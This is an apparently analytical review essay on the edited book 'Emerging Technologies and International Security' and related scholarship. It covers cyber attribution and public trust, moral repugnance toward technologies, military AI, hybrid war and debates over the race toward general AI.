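Ko was therefore right about the direction of the technology, but premature in announcing the end of the profession. These results measure what machines can do but don't cover testers' wages or vacancies, which would show more directly whether testing is a sunset industry. Cheaper testing could even increase demand for people who can interpret the results, if organisations that never paid for a test begin to do so. Ko's more careful forecast, that a few highly skilled people with automated tools will replace large teams, is more plausible.

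### Asking the public for trust

Few members of the public can judge for themselves whether an automated defence works or who carried out an attack. Albasar identifies trust between states and societies as the common theme of the book's third part, and William Hoverd's chapter addresses it most directly. According to its abstract, Hoverd uses the Five Eyes countries' condemnations of Russian and North Korean cyber policy as a case study. Western governments ask their populations to accept the word of intelligence agencies and leaders that these threats are real, at a time when spin and "fake news" have made official claims easier to contest.

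*Technological Threat Attribution, Trust and Confidence*, a 2018 talk by Hoverd on the same subject, gives examples from New Zealand. In February 2018 the head of the country's signals intelligence agency announced that its international partners had attributed NotPetya, a destructive attack aimed mainly at Ukraine, to the Russian government. New Zealand had also expressed concern about reports linking North Korea to WannaCry. Hoverd found no public evidence for these claims beyond the statements themselves.

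Hoverd offers three explanations for why New Zealand made them. The first is that it was showing solidarity with its Five Eyes partners. The second is that it had adopted public blame as a way to hold states to account. The third comes from securitisation theory, which holds that leaders move an issue up the political agenda and justify urgent measures by declaring it a security threat. In this case, those measures included more spending on cyber defence. Hoverd recalls that New Zealand's government used the threat of "jihadi brides" similarly in 2015 and 2016, and that the media found little evidence of the threat.

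A claim can be true even if the evidence for it is secret, and publishing that evidence may reveal how an agency obtained it. Hoverd's remedies allow for this. He advises officials to admit the gap between their claims and the public evidence, to separate ordinary cybercrime from state attacks, and to make more use of the National Cyber Security Centre's annual reports, which already contain some data.

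Governments can sometimes release more evidence. American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry in September 2018 and six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya in October 2020, and published long accounts of the evidence both times. Hoverd's criticism therefore applies best to the first months after an attack, when governments want public support but have released very little. It also applies to small states such as New Zealand, which often repeat an ally's finding and may be unable to publish the evidence for it.

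Deepfakes could make the problem worse, since a government that did release a recording would also have to persuade people that it was real. Curtis Barnes and Tom Barraclough wrote the book's chapter on deepfakes, and Pete Cook wrote the one on 3D-printed firearms. Albasar groups the two together as a discussion of what could happen if malicious people obtained such tools. He reports that this part of the book finds existing laws inadequate and urges states to pass new ones promptly. New laws may be hard to enforce, at least for printed guns, because people who make weapons at home don't need the manufacturers and dealers through whom states usually control firearms.

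Nathan Cooper's chapter on "smart" water points for marginalised communities is more hopeful. Albasar reports that Cooper sees new water technologies as an important remedy for scarcity. Their success depends on how well they fit the social, cultural, political and legal setting, a local example of the book's argument about social context.

### When the public says no

In *“Just wrong”, “disgusting”, “grotesque”*, Dan Weijers (2020), a philosopher at the University of Waikato, considers technologies that the public finds repellent. His main example is the Policy Analysis Market, a prediction market that DARPA funded in 2003 to help predict terrorism and other threats. People in a prediction market trade shares that pay out, say, one dollar if a prediction comes true, so a price of 42 cents implies a probability of about 42 per cent. DARPA hoped to collect information that spies had missed,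 and Weijers estimates that the project would have cost about a million dollars, roughly the cost of one more spy. But a slide at a presentation listed the assassination of Yasser Arafat among the possible predictions. Two senators denounced the project the next day, and the government cancelled it within days.

Weijers calls this reaction moral repugnance, meaning disgust combined with an explicit or implied moral reason. The bioethicist Leon Kass thought that such feelings can express "deep wisdom" even when nobody can explain them. Weijers warns against trusting disgust, noting that Kass also found it morally repugnant to eat ice cream cones in public. He adds that our intuitions are often biased. In his example, one rescue plan is certain to save 200 people, while another, which uses autonomous drones, has a one-in-three chance of saving 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose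 the certain plan, but most choose the drones when the same plans are described as 400 certain deaths against a one-in-three chance that nobody dies.

Weijers does not conclude that officials should ignore outrage. He advises them to assess each complaint, sort it and then act. They should separate its factual claims from its moral ones, check the facts, and ask whether the moral claim fits the complainant's other beliefs. Weijers (2018), in *“Just Wrong,” “Disgusting,” “Grotesque,” “Offensive”*, the slides for an earlier talk, matches nine kinds of repugnance with recommended actions. The simplest three are:

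| Kind of repugnance | Meaning | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The facts are right and the technology is wrong by the person's own moral framework | If common, consider a redesign or stop |
| Mistaken | The person would accept the technology if they knew the facts | Explain the facts and go ahead |
| Dumbfounded | The person is sure it is wrong but cannot say why | If common, investigate further, then go ahead |

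The other kinds cover mixed or unusual cases, such as a person who thinks that a technology does some harm but more good.

The procedure is useful, especially before a project becomes public, but the team that wants the project also judges the objections. In the prediction market case, Weijers accepts that the belief that betting on death is always wrong may be legitimate and widespread, but still treats it as something to manage and not as a reason to stop. Opponents have little reason to trust a review in which the project's own designers can decide that a widely shared moral belief is mistaken. An independent panel could apply the same procedure more credibly. The rescue example also counts against supporters of new technology as much as against its critics, since calling a plan "life-saving" is also a way of framing it.

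Weijers insists that the people who build a technology should be able to accept it themselves. He cites the more than 3,000 Google employees who protested in 2018 against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme. Their protest ended Google's involvement but not the programme. Weijers thinks the protest may also have helped prompt the Pentagon's new AI centre, led by Maven's former leader Jack Shanahan, to look for an ethicist.

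## Reviews of the book and its place in security studies

Searches by title, editor and journal turn up only one full review of the book, published about three years after the book came out. It is by İlgi Doğa Albasar, a research assistant at Işık University and a doctoral student at Kadir Has University in Turkey. Albasar calls the book excellent and timely, and praises its range of topics and the links between its chapters. Albasar thinks the book's most valuable contribution is to stress how poorly mainstream theories of international relations explain the changes that new technologies bring. The book does not offer, or claim to offer, a complete theory of its own.

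One review says little about how the field received the book, but readers can check its criticisms against the chapters and against later events.

### Realism in a book that finds theory inadequate

Albasar notes that the editors think mainstream theory falls short, yet much of the book, especially its first part, works within realism and relies on the concepts of the balance of power and polarity. Albasar grants that the contributors don't follow realism rigidly and that they give other approaches fair consideration.

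From what Albasar reports, the first part's contributors use realist concepts to work out who will gain power and who will become dependent, and don't show those concepts failing. The case against mainstream theory therefore depends on the other two parts, where regimes, companies and public trust matter more.

A realist could reply that the theory was never meant to explain whether citizens believe their intelligence agencies. To show that realism is wrong, not just narrow, the editors would need a case in which technology made one of its predictions about states fail. A company's decision that changed the outcome of a war between two states might be such a case.

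Companies have certainly become harder to ignore. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes a contest between the United States and China in which private laboratories increasingly rival states in power and reach. These laboratories have most of the ability to build new models and most of the knowledge of the models' weaknesses, so governments cannot do without them. This supports the editors' claim that power is moving away from the state, although much of it has gone to a few very large firms rather than to society at large. The shift would still be compatible with realism if governments could compel the firms on their territory to serve them.

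Albasar also suggests that Burton's slogan that technology is what states make of it might be more accurate as "technology is what human beings make of it", since Weijers's chapter shows how much depends on public acceptance. The new wording fits the third part of the book better, but it no longer specifies whose choices a researcher should study.

### Military AI before and after 2022

Albasar objects that many of the discussions become "somewhat hypothetical", because contributors say in several places that military AI is not fully operational and may not be for a long time. This objection applies mainly to the first part of the book. Other chapters cover the Bush administration's use of drones, Russian information warfare and the public blaming of states for cyberattacks, all of which predate the book.

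Albasar's 2023 criticism was already going out of date, even for AI. *Charting AI IR*, Baele and Bukhari's introduction to a scholarly forum on AI in international relations, notes that AI models were searching intercepted Russian army communications for information useful to Ukrainian forces. *Wired* had reported this in April 2022, less than two months into the full-scale invasion. *Bytes and Bullets* (2026), an Irish Times review of Steve Feldstein's book on the AI arms race, links machine-led decision-making to the escalation and lethality of recent conflicts from Ukraine to Gaza.

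Wider military use of AI does not prove the book's predictions right. An army's use of AI to read intercepts shows that the technology works in war, but not that it changes the balance of power. Ukraine would be better evidence if AI had let the weaker side do something it could not otherwise have done, but the effect of AI is hard to separate from that of Western weapons and intelligence.

Speculation was a problem for the whole field. In the same forum, Christopher Whyte, Scott Cuomo and Benjamin Jensen complain that scholars often reason from the supposed characteristics of AI without empirical evidence, and end up describing a world in which everything becomes "bigger, faster, smarter, better". They think this repeats the early work on cyber conflict, which warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". They expect social and institutional factors to determine much of what AI changes, which is close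 to Burton's position.

Some arguments also have to be hypothetical to be useful. Warren and Hillas wanted governments to be more open about autonomous weapons to prevent an accidental war, so they had to make their argument before one happened.

### Hybrid war and armed groups

According to Albasar, the balance of power and polarity have lost some of their meaning, and discussion now focuses mainly on hybrid, proxy and guerrilla warfare. Hybrid warfare combines armed force with means such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Albasar wants scholars to examine how non-state actors use new military technologies in such conflicts.

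The book contains more on hybrid warfare than this suggests, including Ainsworth's chapter on Russia, Hoverd's on state cyberattacks and the chapter on deepfakes. But no chapter is mainly about armed groups and their drones. The editors emphasise the spread of power to non-state actors, so this is a real gap. It was also avoidable, because the Islamic State was already dropping explosives from modified commercial drones in Iraq and Syria by 2017. Emil Archambault, a researcher at Durham University, has since published a comparative study of violent non-state drone use (2022) and a chapter on the Islamic State's drone innovation (2024).

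Albasar is less convincing about the balance of power. The war in Ukraine, already in its second year when the review came out, is a large conventional war between two states. Even the "vicious great-power proxy wars" that the American Enterprise Institute's *A Summit That Distracted from Global Conflict's Future* (2026) describes as the norm, from Ukraine to Hormuz and the Red Sea, are a way for great powers to compete with one another. The balance of power helps explain why a sponsor gives an armed group drones, but explaining what the group does with them requires studying the group itself. The editors' levels of analysis would suit this subject well.

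*Artificial Intelligence and International Conflict in Cyberspace* (Cristiano, Broeders and colleagues, 2023), a later book in the same series, fills part of the gap. It includes a chapter on AI in hybrid and information warfare, and its introduction places most cyber conflict in a "grey zone" between war and peace, where states mainly engage in low-impact hacking, espionage, disinformation and surveillance. Soare also contributed a chapter on AI and Europe's strategic autonomy. Both books appear in Routledge Studies in Conflict, Security and Technology, which publishes work from several disciplines on how rapid technological change affects security.

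### Bias in AI built by democracies

Albasar points out that Soare's chapter, which contrasts authoritarian and democratic uses of technology, omits how AI applications developed in the West reinforce inequalities of gender, race and ethnicity. Evidence of this was available in a 2016 paper, cited in Baele and Bukhari's forum, in which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that software trained on news articles completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

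The omission weakens Soare's contrast, because a government can hold free elections and still use software that misidentifies some citizens more often than others. It weakens the wider argument about regimes less, since authoritarian states also train AI on biased data. Democracies may differ in how easily journalists and courts can expose the bias, and comparing regimes on this point would have strengthened the chapter. Burton's chapter partly makes up for the omission by including the critical scholars' case against facial recognition.

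### A rival design built around stability

The closest comparable book is *Emerging Technologies and International Stability* (Sechser, Narang and Talmadge, 2022), also from Routledge. It grew out of a 2019 issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. Steff, Burton and Soare ask what technologies do at each level of politics, whereas Sechser, Narang and Talmadge ask whether technologies make conflict more likely or more severe. The chapters of the 2022 book move from peacetime competition through deterrence and crises to the escalation of wars, followed by a separate part with three chapters on arms control, 3D printing and the balance between offence and defence.

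Grauer (2020) reviewed the journal issue in *Emerging Technologies and Strategic Stability* and explained its three kinds of stability. Peacetime stability means there is no incentive to race for arms, crisis stability means there is no incentive to strike first, and wartime stability means there is no incentive to escalate a war that has begun. These precise definitions allow the contributors to reach findings that others can test.

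Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used formal models to study growing investment in cyber weapons and found that it helps attackers at first and defenders later. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a program has ten flaws and that each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. An attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is 10 × *p* × (1 − *p*). This number is 0.9 when *p* is 10 per cent, rises to 2.5 at 50 per cent, and falls back to 0.9 at 90 per cent. The calculation assumes that defenders repair a flaw as soon as they find it, which Ko's chapter on cyber autonomy gives good reason to doubt.

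In her own essay, Talmadge found from Cold War evidence that new technologies by themselves rarely created incentives to escalate a war. More often, they sped up pressures that had political or military causes. The editors also hold that "very few technologies fundamentally reshape the dynamics of international conflict". Burton reached a similar conclusion about historical turning points, but Talmadge's is easier to test because it concerns one outcome.

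The two books also cover different uses of 3D printing. In his essay, Tristan Volpe considers how a state that uses the technology in a nuclear programme can show that its intentions are peaceful, perhaps by accepting intrusive monitoring or relying on foreign suppliers for critical parts. Cook's chapter in the 2020 book is about printed firearms.

Grauer admired the journal issue and accepted its main finding, that the direst predictions about arms races and sudden wars were not justified. But he objected that the contributors did not agree on what strategic stability means, and that they tended to examine each technology in isolation, although armies will use them in combination. He also thought their models took too little account of politics and human error. He wanted to know, for instance, what kinds of political system would lead a government to let others verify its peaceful intentions.

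"Emerging Technologies and International Security" is stronger on politics, to which it devotes its whole second part. It also takes technologies one at a time, with separate chapters on drones, blockchain, 3D-printed guns and deepfakes. Its chapters have no shared outcome comparable to stability, so its findings are even harder to combine. Sechser, Narang and Talmadge are a better starting point on whether a new weapon makes war more likely, but the 2020 book is more useful on how technology changes a government's relations with its own citizens, which their design mostly excludes.

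### Chin's history and later research

*War, Technology and the State* (Chin, 2023) addresses some of the same subjects in a single argument. Warren Chin, of King's College London, traces the relationship between war and the state from early modern Europe through the industrial and nuclear revolutions, and asks whether war could eventually unmake the state. Steff, Burton and Soare also believe that states are losing power, but Chin can develop the idea across a whole book. Because he was writing later, he could also use Russia's war in Ukraine to test Western military thinking about future war, as he does in one chapter. Albasar found this kind of evidence missing from the 2020 book.

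It is unclear how far other scholars have used *Emerging Technologies and International Security*. Two later works on its subjects do not cite it. One, Baele and Bukhari's forum, refers to several other edited books on technology and world politics. The other, Colmenares-Zapata's *AI amid the US-China Rivalry* (2025), covers the same subject as Steff's chapter on small states and also starts from realism, but it presents the subject as a gap in the literature.

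Both works cite James Johnson, who wrote the book's chapter on China, but only for his other publications. Perhaps contributors' journal articles reach more readers than chapters in an expensive collection, though two works are a very small sample.

### From AI competition to general AI

None of the chapter titles in *Emerging Technologies and International Security* mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) or the loss of human control over AI. AGI is usually defined as a system that can do a wide range of important tasks at least as well as people, with some autonomy. The omission reflects the book's date and subject. The book came out six months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, an early large language model, and covers technologies that governments were already using, buying or debating. Ko did mention AGI as a requirement for the last phase of cyber autonomy. Warren and Hillas wrote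 about accidental war, the subject closest to loss of control.

By 2025, security studies had a literature on artificial general intelligence (AGI), written partly by people who had earlier written about narrower technologies. Horowitz and Volpe both wrote for the 2019 journal issue. Horowitz was later an editor of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), and Volpe wrote for it. RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers.

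Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate, so a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Brundage thinks the race itself is the danger, because it rewards companies and countries for neglecting safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but the fear of losing a first-mover advantage makes openness less likely.

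James Fearon doubts that AGI would end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. A state planning to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike could never test the plan in real conditions, and the enemy could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from networks. Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. The spread of dangerous capabilities beyond governments is also a theme of the 2020 book, but the stakes in Fearon's scenario are much higher.

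Even if Fearon is right, a government might attack because it wrongly believed that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Karl Mueller and Brundage both raise this possibility. Jacquelyn Schneider offers some evidence against it in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection edited by Brands (2026). According to Alnajar, who reviewed the collection for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Schneider draws on experiments and wargames to argue that fear leads to pre-emptive attack far less often than anger or overconfidence does. But players in a wargame don't risk their own cities, so fear might work differently in a real crisis.

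Hal Brands argues that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage". On the old question of first-mover advantage, Johnson asked why Washington feared losing its lead, whereas Brands treats that lead as a condition of peace. Mark Leonard, another contributor, expects AI to become a commodity, which would erase any such advantage. Alnajar notes that Brands never answers this objection and says in his own conclusion that first movers are "eventually overtaken". The thesis also depends on rivals accepting American superiority, and a government that expected to fall permanently behind might prefer to take risks while it still could.

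An advantage in building AI may not be an advantage in using it, either. In *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, a podcast about Rebecca Patterson's chapter in the same collection, Patterson and Mallaby question the assumption that American success is inevitable. They discuss the economy, but Horowitz's example of the Royal Navy's aircraft carriers suggests that armed forces can make the same mistake.
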